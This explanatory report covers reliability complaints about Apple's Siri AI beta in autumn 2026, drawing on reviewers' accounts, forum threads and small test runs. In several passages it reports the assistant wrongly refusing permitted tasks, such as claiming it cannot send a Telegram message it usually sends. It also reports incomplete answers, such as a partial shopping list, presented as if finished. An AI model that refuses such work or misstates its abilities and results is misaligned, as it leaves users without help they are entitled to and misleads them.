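# Reliability problems reported in Siri AI during its beta in late 2026

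## Siri AI and its beta status in late 2026

Siri AI is Apple's rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant on its phones, tablets, computers and watches. Apple announced it in June 2026 and released it that September with iOS 27, that year's new version of the iPhone operating system. It runs on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The older assistant, which Apple now calls Siri Classic, remains available. In November 2026 Apple still labelled Siri AI a beta, meaning that people could use it but Apple did not yet consider it finished.

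In autumn 2026, reviewers and owners reported that Siri AI sometimes gave no answer, responded slowly, refused without explanation or returned incomplete results. In November, Apple began letting any developer connect an app to Siri AI for testing, so that the assistant could eventually place orders or book tables in third-party apps. How relevant the complaints are to that plan depends partly on what people were using and when.

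### What Siri AI added

In its announcement of 8 June, Apple (2026) highlighted personal context, its term for Siri AI's ability to search the user's own messages, email, photos and other content. For example, a user can ask for the restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or for the confirmation number in an old hotel email. Siri AI can also search third-party apps if their developers add the apps' content to Spotlight, Apple's search index.

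Siri AI can also use whatever is on the screen. In Apple's example, a user with a text about a potluck dinner on screen discusses with Siri what to bring, then has it add a recipe to the Notes app. Users can now ask follow-up questions, where they once gave single commands. A separate Siri app saves past conversations and syncs them across a person's devices. Siri AI searches the web to answer general questions.

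Finally, Apple added more app actions, which are operations that Siri AI can run inside an app, such as drafting an email or editing and sharing a set of photos. Some third-party apps supported them from the start. In its launch text, quoted in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Michael Tsai, 2026), Apple mentions texting a friend in WhatsApp and playing a book on Audible, and promises email drafts in Microsoft Outlook "soon".

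Siri AI can run only the actions in its library. *Siri AI Beta* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Benjamin Mayo, a writer for the news site 9to5Mac, who explained in August that Siri AI can take in a snapshot of the screen but cannot operate an app's buttons and menus by itself. Some other AI agents, including Claude and Codex, can move the mouse on a Mac and keep working until the task is done.

### The models behind it

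Siri AI relies on five models that Apple calls the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, or AFM. Two of them, AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Core Advanced, run on the device. According to Apple's technical introduction to the models, Core has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and Core Advanced has 20 billion, of which it uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. Core Advanced works only on newer hardware, where it provides more expressive voices and more accurate dictation.

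The other three models run on servers, and one, AFM 3 Cloud, handles most of Siri's work. In a review of the Mac version quoted by Tsai, Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica wrote that most requests fail without an internet connection. Apple runs its server models on a system called Private Cloud Compute, which it says does not store personal data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple.

Google contributed to all five models. iDrop News' *Siri Isn't Gemini* quotes Apple's description of them as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Apple distilled them from versions of Gemini, Google's model family. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. Because the resulting models are different from Gemini, tests of Gemini do not measure how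 Siri AI performs.

A component that Apple calls the system orchestrator links Siri AI to the Spotlight index and to a set of tools for apps, both of which stay on the device. A spoken request to text a friend the address of a hotel, for example, needs speech recognition, a network connection, a server model, the index of the user's mail and the action that sends a message. A fault in any of these can spoil the result, and the user does not see which one failed.

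Federico Viticci, the editor of the Apple site MacStories, thought Apple's models were weaker than its competitors'. But Viticci (2026) explains in *iOS and iPadOS 27* that Siri AI won him over because it is built into the device, can draw on the user's personal context and can act in the apps people already use. If he is right, much of the product's value lies in requests that pass through many parts of the system.

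### From the 2025 postponement to the iOS 27.3 betas

In June 2024, Apple first showed a version of Siri that could use personal context and act across apps. That November, it let developers start testing how their apps would pass on-screen content to the assistant. AppleInsider's *Developers can begin work on an app intent system* gave 2025 as the expected release year for the smarter Siri.

Apple postponed the Siri features on 7 March 2025. It told Daring Fireball, a blog about Apple, that they were taking longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them in the coming year. In June, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told the company's developer conference that the work needed more time to reach Apple's standard of quality. Greg Joswiak, the head of marketing, told the Wall Street Journal that month that shipping a product with an error rate Apple found unacceptable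 would have disappointed customers more than the delay did. He gave no figure for the error rate.

Particle.news' *Apple Tests Voice-First Siri App Intents Ahead of Spring 2026 Launch*, a digest of news reports, also attributes the earlier delays to accuracy problems. It describes internal trials with apps including Uber, Amazon and WhatsApp, and a release planned for spring 2026 with iOS 26.4. The new assistant instead came with iOS 27, after a delay that Viticci puts at two years. By then Apple had rebuilt Siri on new models, so whatever error rate worried Joswiak in 2025 does not measure the reliability of the product people used in 2026.

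| Date | What Apple did | Who could use the result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2026 | Announced Siri AI and put it into test versions of iOS 27 | Developers in Apple's developer programme |
| 14 September 2026 | Released iOS 27, with Siri AI as a beta in English | Owners of supported devices, with regional exceptions |
| 26 October 2026 | Released iOS 27.2, which added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish | The same owners, in six languages |
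| 3 November 2026 | Released the iOS 27.3 betas, with a developer preview of new app connections | Developers testing their own apps |
| Spring 2027 (planned) | Will accept App Store submissions that use the new connections | Users of those apps, once they are out |

Mayo wrote in August, in a passage quoted by Tsai, that Apple had yet to confirm whether Siri AI would arrive with iOS 27 or later in the year. Reviewers were publishing their impressions of unfinished versions of iOS 27 by July. On 14 September, Apple (2026) announced that Siri AI was "rolling out as a beta in English", with five more languages to follow in October.

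They followed on 26 October, according to Apple's newsroom list of announcements. Washenko (2026), in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*, reported the release the same day, and Tsai (2026), in *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2*, quotes the list of languages. Stinson (2026), in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, reports that the update also changed how Siri AI remembers a user's preferences and past conversations. Apple had issued iOS 27.0.1 and iOS 27.1 in the weeks before, so a complaint from September and one from November may concern noticeably different software.

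The dates and exceptions also limited who could report problems, so the autumn's reports do not represent iPhone owners as a whole. On the iPhone, Siri AI needs a 15 Pro or a later model. Apple said in June that it would not at first offer the assistant on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, though it would on Macs, watches and the Vision Pro headset there. It also said it would not offer the assistant on any device in China until it had dealt with regulatory requirements. For the six weeks before iOS 27.2, everyone using Siri AI did so in English.

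### Two things called "testing"

Writers used the word "testing" in November 2026 for two different things: the beta that the public could use, and the preview for developers.

Siri AI is a beta feature included in the ordinary release of iOS 27. According to Stinson, owners switch it on manually in the settings. They can go back by turning Siri off, turning it on again and selecting Siri Classic. On the Mac, Cunningham writes, people who opt out of the beta can choose Siri Classic or no Siri at all. The arrangement confused even professionals such as David Pogue, a technology writer quoted by Tsai, who called the September release "the final version". As of 9 November, according to Stinson, Apple had still not set a date for a full launch.

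Apple promises less by labeling Siri AI a beta, but people were using it for real errands with their own mail and messages. Their experience is better evidence about daily use than a laboratory demonstration would be. That evidence is still biased, because owners who lose patience can return to Siri Classic. Those who still had Siri AI switched on in November may have been more tolerant, or it may have worked well for them.

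The developer preview began on 3 November, when Hardy (2026) reported in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* that developers could begin connecting their apps. It requires the 27.3 betas, which are test versions of Apple's operating systems. Until then, developers had to fit an app's functions into categories that Apple had chosen. The preview lets any app offer its own actions through App Intents, Apple's framework for telling the system what an app can do, and lets developers combine several actions into a "skill". Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Open to "All" Developers*, quotes Apple's examples, which include checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order.

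Ordinary customers cannot yet use these new connections. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reported that developers could test internally at once and submit apps to the App Store "in spring", which from November 2026 means spring 2027. The public's complaints are therefore not direct evidence of how well the new app actions work, but they are indirectly relevant because they concern the assistant that will have to choose and run those actions.

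Two articles on the technology site BGR cover the public beta, but are easy to misread as covering the developer preview because they appeared within a week of it. Stinson's article was published on 9 November, and *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026) a day earlier. The "testing phase" in the summary of Persaud's article is the beta she had been using on her own devices.

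### Reliability, consistency and two kinds of failure

Reliability is how dependably an assistant does what it is able to do. If someone asks for a ten-minute timer on a hundred evenings and gets one on 97 of them, the assistant is fairly reliable at setting timers. Reliability is separate from range, which is the set of things the assistant is able to do. Siri AI's inability to press an app's buttons is a limit on its range, so making it more reliable would not remove that limit. Users can mistake one problem for the other, because a refusal may mean that Siri AI has no suitable action or that it has one and failed to use it.

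Consistency, one part of reliability, means that the same request gets the same result each time. An assistant is inconsistent if it tells a patient in the morning that Thursday's dentist appointment is at half past two, then says in the evening that there is no appointment, although the calendar has not changed.

An overall success rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in one request or spread across many. If an assistant is given ten different requests ten times each and succeeds 90 times out of 100, it may have failed at one request every time or at each request once. People can learn to avoid a request that never works, but if every request fails one time in ten, they have to check all of them.

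A visible failure is one that the user notices at once. For example, a cook with wet hands asks for music and none plays. The cook loses a few seconds and some patience, but can ask again or wash their hands and press play.

A silent failure is a wrong or incomplete result that looks like success. For example, a tenant might ask for every email from the landlord this year and get four of the six, with no sign that any are missing. The tenant may never find out, or may find out only when a dispute depends on one of the missing emails. People can report only the failures they notice, so complaints from owners will tend to undercount the silent ones.

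## Failures described by reviewers and owners

In her BGR article of 8 November, Persaud describes opening Siri, seeing the bubble that shows it is active, asking a question and getting only silence. She writes that this does not happen every time, but often enough to be "a trend". She had been using Siri AI since Apple launched it as a beta.

She also has trouble with her Apple Watch. When she speaks to it, her iPhone answers instead if the phone is too close, sometimes even in another room. The only remedy she has found is to press and hold the Digital Crown, the dial on the side of the Watch. At other times the Watch does not respond even when the iPhone is nowhere in sight, and she has ended up shouting "Hey Siri" at it in the street.

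Persaud compares Siri AI with Google's Gemini assistant on a Pixel phone and watch. She finds Gemini better at picking the device she is talking to, and says it rarely fails to start. Overall, she considers Siri AI worse than Gemini but thinks it is making progress.

Despite these failures, including times when she asked a single question and got no reply, Persaud calls Siri AI a "huge upgrade". She asked it to confirm the dates and location of an upcoming vacation, and it found both in her email within seconds. When she asked about the airport transfer with the booking on screen, it found a group chat in which a friend had confirmed that the transfer was free. At her request, it then opened a message window so she could check the booking with the friend.

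Most other first-hand accounts from autumn 2026 also mix praise and complaint. Together, they describe six kinds of failure: no response, a response from the wrong device, long delays, unexplained demands to unlock the phone, refusals to do tasks that Siri AI had done before, and incomplete or false results.

### No answer, or an answer from the wrong device

In *These Are The 5 Most Annoying Things About iOS 27* (BGR, 27 November 2026), Adorno also reports that Siri AI would keep "thinking" and return nothing, or would be unavailable altogether. He asked for some indication of failure, so that he would know when to stop waiting and try something else.

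In *Siri is broken*, the programmer Dave Pearson described how Siri behaved on his Watch ten days after the release of iOS 27. He mostly uses Siri to set timers and reminders, and after he updated his devices, these requests failed more often than not. Siri either said that his main device was unavailable, which he took to mean the iPhone in his pocket, or timed out after a wait. Speaking to the iPhone directly worked no better.

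Other people reported repeatedly seeing the message "Sorry, something went wrong" when they started Siri. Mayo (2026), in *Five ways that the new Siri AI is frustrating*, attributes this error to a network problem. It is one of five categories into which he sorted the complaints he had seen on social media by 20 September.

*Siri AI broken*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, describes a similar message that a tester got over the summer. The tester asked several times when the next Friday the 13th would be, and each time got "Uh oh, something went wrong." Other simple questions produced the same error, and restarting the phone and checking the connection didn't help. A second person had seen the error since the first test version. An Apple engineer asked for a formal bug report, then said that Apple does not share updates on specific reports in the forum. Outsiders therefore cannot tell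 whether Apple fixed this fault before September or whether Mayo's readers were seeing the same one.

Apple admitted users gradually through a waitlist, and some people who thought they were using Siri AI may still have been using the old Siri. In *Experience with Siri AI*, another thread from the summer, the owner of an iPhone 17 Pro reported that the settings had switched to "Siri (Beta)" but that the old Siri still appeared. The phone was still completing its setup. An owner could easily blame Siri AI for the old Siri's answers. Someone else in the thread found that conversations did not sync between a Mac and an iPhone, then reported a little later that syncing had started to work by itself.

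Persaud writes that her iPhone also answered for her Watch before the Siri AI update, even when she held the Watch to her mouth and spoke quietly. Apple's new models therefore did not cause the problem, but they did not fix it either. *Siri AI is live, and a lot of people are still waiting* (2026), on the website MacDailyNews, lists "odd Watch behavior" among the first week's complaints but gives no details.

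*Siri Successes and Failures*, a log posted on 30 October by the podcaster behind Podfeet Podcasts, describes Siri responding when it was not being addressed (podfeet, 2026). The podcaster was reading an old blog post aloud to an audience and reached a sarcastic line thanking Siri for a great job. A HomePod mini, Apple's small speaker, replied that it was always nice to be appreciated, though the podcaster had not meant to ask it anything. The response was harmless, and the log does not specify which version of Siri the speaker was running, so the incident is weak evidence about Siri AI.

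### Delays on simple commands

Complaints that Siri AI is slow are mostly about short commands, which the older Siri could run almost at once. At the end of a walk, podfeet tells an Apple Watch from one house away to open the garage door through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices. The door used to start moving within a few seconds. With Siri AI, podfeet has to keep the Digital Crown pressed for a full second after speaking, or the Watch does not register the command. Even when it does, the command takes another 5 to 10 seconds to reach HomeKit.

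According to davep, requests on his Watch took about 20 seconds when they worked. They had been nearly instant before, because his Watch could process speech without another device. He thinks he lost that benefit when he updated.

Wirth (2026), in *4 Disadvantages Of Using The New Siri (And How To Switch Back)*, found that turning on lights, setting reminders and adding calendar events took at least twice as long as before, and sometimes much longer. He calls this evidence anecdotal. He also tried dozens of commands with his phone in airplane mode, and none worked. This goes further than Cunningham's finding that most requests on the Mac need a connection. On a bad network, even a request to turn on a light in the same room may fail.

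Some people who like Siri AI also complain about the delays. The blogger Nick Heer calls it "*really* capable software now", but his main complaint in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal* (2026) is that pausing audio, which he thinks should be instant, takes several seconds. A commenter on the MacDailyNews article thinks Siri AI is much better than its predecessor but "a bit slow".

Slowness is therefore the best-supported complaint. People with different opinions of the product, writing in different months, noticed it in the same kinds of command. Their figures are still rough, because Wirth, davep and podfeet all give estimates and compare the new assistant with their memory of the old one. Heer isn't certain that pausing used to be instant, but he remembers it being at least a little faster.

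The older Siri was slow for some users. In *Siri responsiveness continues to be slow* (2025), a post on Apple's support forum, a HomePod owner complained that adding potatoes to a grocery list was no longer almost instant. The owner had noticed the change about three years earlier, and Siri also said more and more often that it could not complete the request. Someone who moved from that HomePod to Siri AI might not notice any decline.

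During a long delay, users also cannot easily tell whether Siri has failed. After 15 seconds of silence, davep cannot know whether his timer is about to start or he should ask again. If he asks again and both requests succeed, he has two timers.

### Demands to unlock the phone and refusals

While listening to technology podcasts on walks, the podcaster podfeet asks Siri to set reminders to look things up at home. This usually works, but sometimes Siri AI responds that the iPhone has to be unlocked first. Podfeet is always wearing an unlocked Apple Watch when this happens and "cannot find a pattern" in the failures.

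Some requests to unlock the phone protect the owner's privacy, because otherwise anyone who picked up a locked phone could have the owner's messages read aloud. Apple may well have intended the behavior behind one complaint that Stinson collected from Reddit, where users objected that Siri AI would not read messages until they unlocked the phone. A security rule seems less likely to explain podfeet's experience, because the same sort of request works on one walk and not on another.

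*Siri in iOS 18.4 is getting worse before it gets better*, posted on AppleInsider's forum, reports that the older Siri also sometimes demanded that the user unlock the phone when asked when the next trip was. Apple has a setting that is supposed to allow Siri while the phone is locked. The new models cannot be the whole explanation for this failure or for the confusion between Watch and iPhone.

The refusals podfeet describes involve Telegram, a third-party messaging app. The podcaster uses it for most messages to friends and family, and often asks Siri to send one during a walk. Siri AI usually sent the message, but recently it had sometimes replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't send a Telegram."

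This reply is misleading, because Siri AI can send Telegram messages and does so on most of podfeet's walks. An owner who heard it on a first attempt would reasonably conclude that Siri AI didn't support Telegram and might never ask again.

Mayo says some disappointed users expected Siri AI to do things that Apple had never promised. In *is siri useful now*, a thread on the Apple news site MacRumors' forum, someone asked it to adjust the colors in some travel pictures, and it offered only to explain how to do this in the Photos app. Siri AI also told podfeet that it could not switch on Voice Control, an accessibility feature for operating a device by speech. Both cases probably reflect limits on the range of tasks Siri AI can do.

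Stinson also mentions, with little detail, complaints from Reddit that Siri AI fails to turn on lights and that it does not register commands from people with certain accents. The accent complaint deserves more attention than it has had, because if Siri AI fails for particular speakers, they will encounter the failure repeatedly, while reviewers with other accents may never see it.

### Incomplete and false results

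The clearest example of an incomplete result is in Stinson's article of 9 November. A Reddit user who was buying groceries asked Siri AI to mark some items off a list, which it did, and then asked for the remaining items. At home, the shopper found that Siri AI had left some out, "tested it over and over" and got the same half-right response.

In the store this was a silent failure, and the shopper found the error only when it was too late to be useful.

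Nick, a commenter on the MacDailyNews article who had used Siri AI on and off for a week, described another failure. He asked it to open his "finances" note, and it told him that he had no notes about finances, although the first pinned note in his app was titled "Finances 2026". When he asked for that exact title, the note opened. Nick objected that an AI assistant should not require him to memorize titles.

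He also asked for an address a friend had texted him in May. Siri AI misread the question as a command and asked whether to send part of his own sentence to the friend as a message. Nick said no, so the message was not sent. In these accounts, this was the closest Siri AI came to doing something its user had not asked for.

Adorno had trouble searching his own content too. When he asked about a fairly recent conversation about books with a friend in Apple's Messages app, Siri AI suggested what he calls completely random titles. He also says that Visual Intelligence, Apple's feature for asking about what the camera sees, tends to get addresses wrong. In his experience, Siri AI works very well at times but mostly guesses or gets information wrong, and he would rather be told when it doesn't have the answer.

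The summer testers found a smaller silent failure. According to a post in *Experience with Siri AI*, clicking to copy a link displayed "copied" but put nothing on the clipboard.

The people in these stories caught the errors because they could check the answers. The shopper had the list, Nick could see his note, and Adorno remembered the conversation. But people often ask an assistant about things they have forgotten. While recording a video about an app called Blip, podfeet vaguely remembered donating to it and asked Siri AI. It replied that Blip had sent a thank-you email on 23 July 2025, and that podfeet had completed a reminder to donate on 27 July. Podfeet could look up the email because the answer gave its date, but would have had little chance of noticing a mistake if Siri AI had only said yes.

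Favorable accounts may contain errors that nobody found, because a user who gets a quick, plausible answer has little reason to check it.

The table gives the date of each main report and what is known about the software. Most writers give no exact version number, so the date is often the best guide to which version they used.

| Failure | Source and date | Software | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
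| Error message in reply to a simple question | *Siri AI broken*, summer | Test versions of iOS 27 | On every attempt |
| Note not found | Nick, commenting on MacDailyNews, 21 September | iOS 27, before 27.2 | One note described; the exact title worked |
| Watch requests that time out or take about 20 seconds | davep, 24 September | iOS 27, before 27.2 | Timed out or failed more often than not |
| HomeKit command delayed by 5 to 10 seconds | podfeet, 30 October | iOS 27, exact version unknown | Routine |
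| Demand to unlock the phone | podfeet, 30 October | iOS 27, exact version unknown | Sometimes, with no pattern found |
| Refusal to send a Telegram message | podfeet, 30 October | iOS 27, exact version unknown | Sometimes, and only lately |
| Simple commands at least twice as slow | Wirth, 1 November | iOS 27, exact version unknown | Routine |
| No reply to a question | Persaud, 8 November | iOS 27, exact version unknown | Often enough to be "a trend" |
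| iPhone answers for the Watch | Persaud, 8 November | iOS 27 and earlier versions | Whenever the iPhone is too close |
| Incomplete shopping list | Reddit user in Stinson, 9 November | iOS 27, exact version unknown | The same result each time |
| Unrelated book titles | Adorno, 27 November | iOS 27, before 27.3 | One example given |
| No end to "thinking" | Adorno, 27 November | iOS 27, before 27.3 | A number of times |

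### Failures that repeat and failures that come and go

The shopping list went wrong the same way each time, but podfeet could not predict when a reminder or a Telegram message would fail. This difference affects what a user can do about a failure and how easily Apple can find its cause.

If Siri AI failed at random on one request in ten, the chance of five failures in a row would be one in 100,000. The shopper does not say how many times "over and over" was, but a run of identical errors suggests that something about that list, or the way the shopper asked, caused the failure every time. However, Siri AI keeps track of a conversation, so if the shopper repeated the question in the same one, it may have reused its earlier answer, and the attempts would not have been separate tests.

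Siri AI gave the same wrong answer about the shopping list every time. Asking an assistant twice can expose an intermittent error, but here it would only have given the shopper false confidence.

Random failures are also harder to deal with because a developer may not see them in testing. If an app action fails one time in ten, there is about a 35% chance that ten trial runs will all succeed.

A failure that seems random may have a cause that the user can't see, such as a weak signal or a small difference in wording. On the Mac, the podcaster podfeet uses TextExpander, a program that replaces typed abbreviations with longer pieces of text. Sometimes TextExpander pasted whatever was on the clipboard instead. After some observation, podfeet worked out that this happened only when there was text on the clipboard and Siri AI had been opened with a keyboard shortcut, not through the Siri app.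 Typing the same abbreviation a second time then worked. Podfeet is "98% certain" that the fault is Siri's.

Another bug on the Mac disappeared within weeks. Selecting a past conversation in the Siri app sometimes opened a window belonging to another program, most often the settings of Bartender, a utility for organizing the menu bar. Pat Dengler, an acquaintance of podfeet's, reproduced the bug. The podcaster reported it to Apple without expecting much, and on 30 October wrote that it no longer happened with macOS 27.2. It is not known whether the report led to the fix.

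Wirth, Persaud, Stinson and Adorno all published other complaints after the 27.2 updates of 26 October. They may have been describing earlier problems, though, and none of them compares the same request before and after the updates.

### How many of the failures involve third-party apps

The refusals to send Telegram messages are the only clear case of Siri AI failing to run an action in a third-party app. TextExpander and Bartender are also third-party apps, but the TextExpander problem affected typing and the Bartender problem opened unwanted windows. Neither involved asking Siri AI to do something in the app. The Reddit user does not name the app that held the shopping list, so it is unclear whether that failure involved a third-party app.

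The remaining complaints mostly concern Apple's own software, including timers, reminders, Notes, Calendar and Messages. Household devices such as lights and garage doors may be made by other companies, but podfeet's command, at least, goes through Apple's HomeKit.

The best evidence about third-party apps is favorable. Karandeep Singh, who lives in India and uses both an iPhone and a Google Pixel, expected Gemini to beat Siri AI easily. But *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most* (Singh, 2026) describes Siri AI going through the day's tasks in TickTick, a to-do app, and adding and managing entries without Singh having to name the app each time. Singh also uses Siri AI several times a week to add groceries to a cart in Blinkit, an Indian delivery app.

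Gemini did worse with the same to-do app. When asked to add a task to TickTick, it added it to Google Tasks without checking first. Singh points out that the result depends on where a person lives. In North America, Gemini connects to services such as Instacart, which Singh cannot use, while Apple's team in India worked with local developers to support Siri AI.

Filling a cart in Blinkit is close to the kind of errand Apple hopes to make common with the developer preview, though a wrong item costs nothing until someone pays for it. Singh's and podfeet's accounts both predate the preview, so they describe the third-party connections that already existed.

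### Favorable accounts of everyday use

Viticci had used Siri AI the longest of those who wrote favorably about it. He was not impressed when he first tried it in June, but by September he was calling it "a breath of fresh air". He still thought it could not replace ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question.

Others formed a favorable opinion sooner. Christoffel (2026) wrote *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for* after using a test version for a month. One poster in the MacRumors thread used Siri AI daily and found it as good as Gemini for ordinary purposes. MacDailyNews, in a comment on its own list of complaints, called it a "huge improvement" and advised people to give it time. Singh and Heer wrote within a month of the public release, so they can describe new habits but not how well the assistant works over a year.

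David Pogue tested Siri AI with a long list of requests and was impressed. Heer, responding to Pogue, was also impressed, but his biggest obstacle was remembering that Siri could now do more. He thinks other people will have to overcome fifteen years of distrust. If he is right, some owners still ask only for timers and music, where Siri AI's slowness is most annoying and its new abilities matter least.

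Reviewers and owners often praise Siri AI for some tasks and criticize it for others. podfeet dislikes waiting for the garage door, but was delighted when Siri AI found the pickup date for an order of two Apple devices and linked to the email with the order number. When podfeet called a Las Vegas hotel to change a reservation, the iPhone displayed the confirmation number before anyone answered. Wirth calls Siri AI the best feature of iOS 27 by far, but suggests in the same article that many people should turn it off until Apple fixes it.

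This makes sense if people judge the two kinds of task by different standards. Finding a donation in last year's email impresses them because the old Siri couldn't do it. But the old Siri could already set a timer, so they are unlikely to be impressed when that now takes 20 seconds.

Users disagree most about how well Siri AI searches personal content. It did this well for Persaud and podfeet, and badly for Nick and Adorno. The four users had different data and asked different questions, and nobody has tried the same search on all of their phones.

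Opinions also differ on iOS 27 as a whole. Viticci considers it the most stable version he has ever tested, and says this had been true since the first developer beta. Adorno complains about constant indexing that drains the battery, poor message syncing and bugs on the iPhone Duo, Apple's folding phone. They were not judging quite the same thing, because Viticci published in September, before Apple began taking orders for the Duo in October.

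### What these reports can and cannot establish

One credible report is enough to show that a failure happens. A report is stronger when the user gives the exact request and reply, as the tester who asked about Friday the 13th did, or when a second person can reproduce the problem. General statements such as Adorno's "largely unreliable" are harder to use because a reader cannot tell which requests they cover.

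The reports cannot show how often Siri AI fails, because the number of complaints also depends on how many people use it, how many requests they make, and what share of failures they post about. For example, if ten million people each made ten requests a day, one request in 1,000 failed, and people posted about one failure in 10,000, there would be ten complaints a day. There would also be ten a day if one request in 100 failed and people posted about one failure in 100,000, even though the failure rate would be ten times higher.

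People are also much more likely to post when something annoys them. The shopping list story, for example, comes from a Reddit thread whose web address includes the words "Siri AI absolutely sucks after the public release". People who had no trouble with Siri AI would have had little reason to join in.

The articles are also selective about which faults they cover. According to BGR's page data, the ideas for all three of its pieces, by Persaud, Stinson and Adorno, came from social media, as did Mayo's five categories. Several articles can therefore draw on the same few popular posts, and treating them as separate evidence would count some complaints twice. Static Media owns both BGR and SlashGear, which published Wirth's article. Three of the four articles are numbered lists of faults, a format that requires the writer to find four or five. However, Persaud, Wirth and Adorno all describe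 things that happened on their own devices, so they were not just repeating what they had read.

Favorable accounts are selective too. Technology writers like trying new features and are good at working out what an assistant can do. A win over Gemini also makes a better headline than a verdict that Siri AI is fine. Some of the harshest complaints from the summer came from people using unfinished software. A poster in the MacRumors thread pointed out that most of the problems others raised there were already on Apple's published list of known issues.

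Three writers give a rough frequency. Reminders and Telegram messages work "most of the time" for podfeet, while requests failed more often than not for davep. Adorno writes that Siri AI guesses or gets things wrong most of the time. All three could be right about their own devices and requests, but these are general impressions and differ too much to give a typical failure rate.

The Podfeet log comes closest to a fair record, because it includes successes as well as failures and the podcaster plans to continue it. But it records only the times when Siri AI delights the podcaster or fails badly, and leaves out the hundreds of ordinary requests in between. Estimating a failure rate requires choosing the requests before knowing how they will turn out and counting every result.

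## Tests using a fixed list of requests

In the week that Apple released iOS 27, David Pogue gave Siri AI 125 requests and published the results. Unlike a collection of complaints, his results include the successes. Other reviewers had run smaller tests over the summer, but on unfinished versions of iOS 27.

### Pogue's 125 requests

Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), a post by the Apple writer Jason Snell, quotes Pogue's explanation for his test. Pogue had used the test versions all summer, "growing more and more excited", and wanted to see how often the released version "gets things right". He knew the assistant well by September, so he may have asked mainly for things he already knew it could do, in words he knew it would understand.

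In *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, a postscript to the test, Pogue (2026) says the requests ranged from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?" Pogue both made the requests and judged the answers. He could check a license number against the card, but the other question is much harder to mark. If Siri AI leaves out someone who is waiting, a tester who has also forgotten that person will count the answer as correct.

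Six Colors mentions "some surprising successes and a few failures" without giving numbers. Snell thinks the failures show where Apple should improve Siri AI, especially by connecting it to more apps, including Health, Apple's app for exercise and medical data. So at least some of the failures probably happened because Siri AI wasn't connected to the apps it needed.

A tester who posted a list of requests on MacRumors Forums found similar limits in the first test version. When asked about the tester's last workout, Siri AI replied, "Nothing found in Calendar." It also could not report how often the front door had opened that day or which song they skipped most.

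In August, Mayo wrote in *The New Siri AI* that users can "pretty reliably depend" on Siri AI to find and run an app action if one exists. If missing actions were the only cause of failure, the same few requests on Pogue's list would fail each time he repeated it. But Siri AI sometimes refused to handle the podcaster podfeet's Telegram messages even though it had the action to do so.

### Twenty-four hours of requests

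On 28 September, Pogue published the Siri app's log of his requests from a hectic 24 hours that included a flight from New York to Austin. He picked that day so that readers could "see the potential".

He describes 14 requests made between Wednesday evening and 8 p.m. on Thursday, and reports no problem with 12 of them. Siri AI gave him his hotel loyalty number. It also named a barbecue restaurant from an earlier trip, citing his photos, and he later found the photo that confirmed this.

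In one failed request, Pogue asked for a picture of himself with Tim Cook to show a stranger, and Siri AI said it couldn't find any. Pogue concedes that he had never labeled Cook's face in his photo collection. When he asked instead for photos of himself at Apple Park, the company's headquarters, Siri AI found them.

The other failure was harder to spot. Pogue was hungry between two events and asked for the closest food of any kind. Siri AI suggested Farmer's Fridge, 450 feet away, and showed a map. He ran there in 98-degree heat and found that it was a vending machine inside a locked federal building.

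A tester who asked the same question at a desk would probably have marked the answer correct, since the machine existed and was nearby. Pogue discovered the problem only because he was hungry and went to the machine. Tests in which nobody acts on the answer will miss errors like this one.

Two failures in 14 requests is not a usable failure rate, because Pogue already knew how the day had gone when he chose it. Owners could estimate their own rates by choosing a week in advance and checking every log entry from that week. They would also need to note the times when Siri AI did not hear them, because the log would probably omit those.

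### Apple's demonstrations, repeated in June

Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (17 June 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce three demonstrations from Apple's launch event. The reviewer used the first developer beta of iOS 27, three months before the public release, and replaced the interests and files in Apple's demonstrations with their own. Because Apple had chosen the kinds of task, the reviewer could not pick easy ones, but Apple presumably chose tasks that Siri AI did well.

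| Demonstration | What the reviewer asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concert | Where the singer Alice Merton is playing | Wrong; missed a festival in Germany that month |
| Concert | The date of a Phoebe Bridgers show in Detroit | Correct |
| Concert | How to get tickets | Correct |
| Concert | A reminder to sign up for the ticket lottery | Worked |
| Concert | One of the singer's new songs | Played, after a longer wait than expected |
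| Party | Big sports events in Ohio | Answered |
| Party | Dishes inspired by a Cleveland–Cincinnati baseball game | Answered, with one odd suggestion |
| Party | The dessert the reviewer had made for a party | Right dessert, but dated six years ago instead of last month |
| Party | A menu that combined these | Made, as a table |
| Party | A shopping list in the Reminders app | Made, but incomplete |
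| Files | A comparison of two 1980s computer brochures | Made, as a table |
| Files | A related email conversation | Found |
| Files | An explanation of a fault in the old computers | Reasonable, with sources |
| Files | An email to the person in that conversation | Drafted |

The reviewer concluded that Siri AI did as well as in Apple's examples in nearly all the tests. That is a fair summary if the concert demonstration is allowed a second attempt. Siri AI got the first artist wrong, as did ChatGPT, and the reviewer then started over with another artist. If only the first attempt counted, Siri AI would have failed that test.

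The shopping list is the most worrying result for anyone who wants Siri AI to act in apps. It included ground beef for chili, but no beans, onions or tomato sauce, and it gave no quantities. Siri AI had carried out the action in Reminders correctly, so the list looked finished, and a shopper might not have noticed the gaps until they started cooking. Apple's demonstration ended with Siri sending the menu to a group chat, which the reviewer does not describe trying.

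The reviewer also describes seven other requests, mostly from a week of ordinary use. Siri AI found the email confirming a preordered book, identified the dishes the reviewer had promised to bring to a breakfast, and found the recipe for one of them. It also identified a podcast episode that several minutes of Googling had not turned up.

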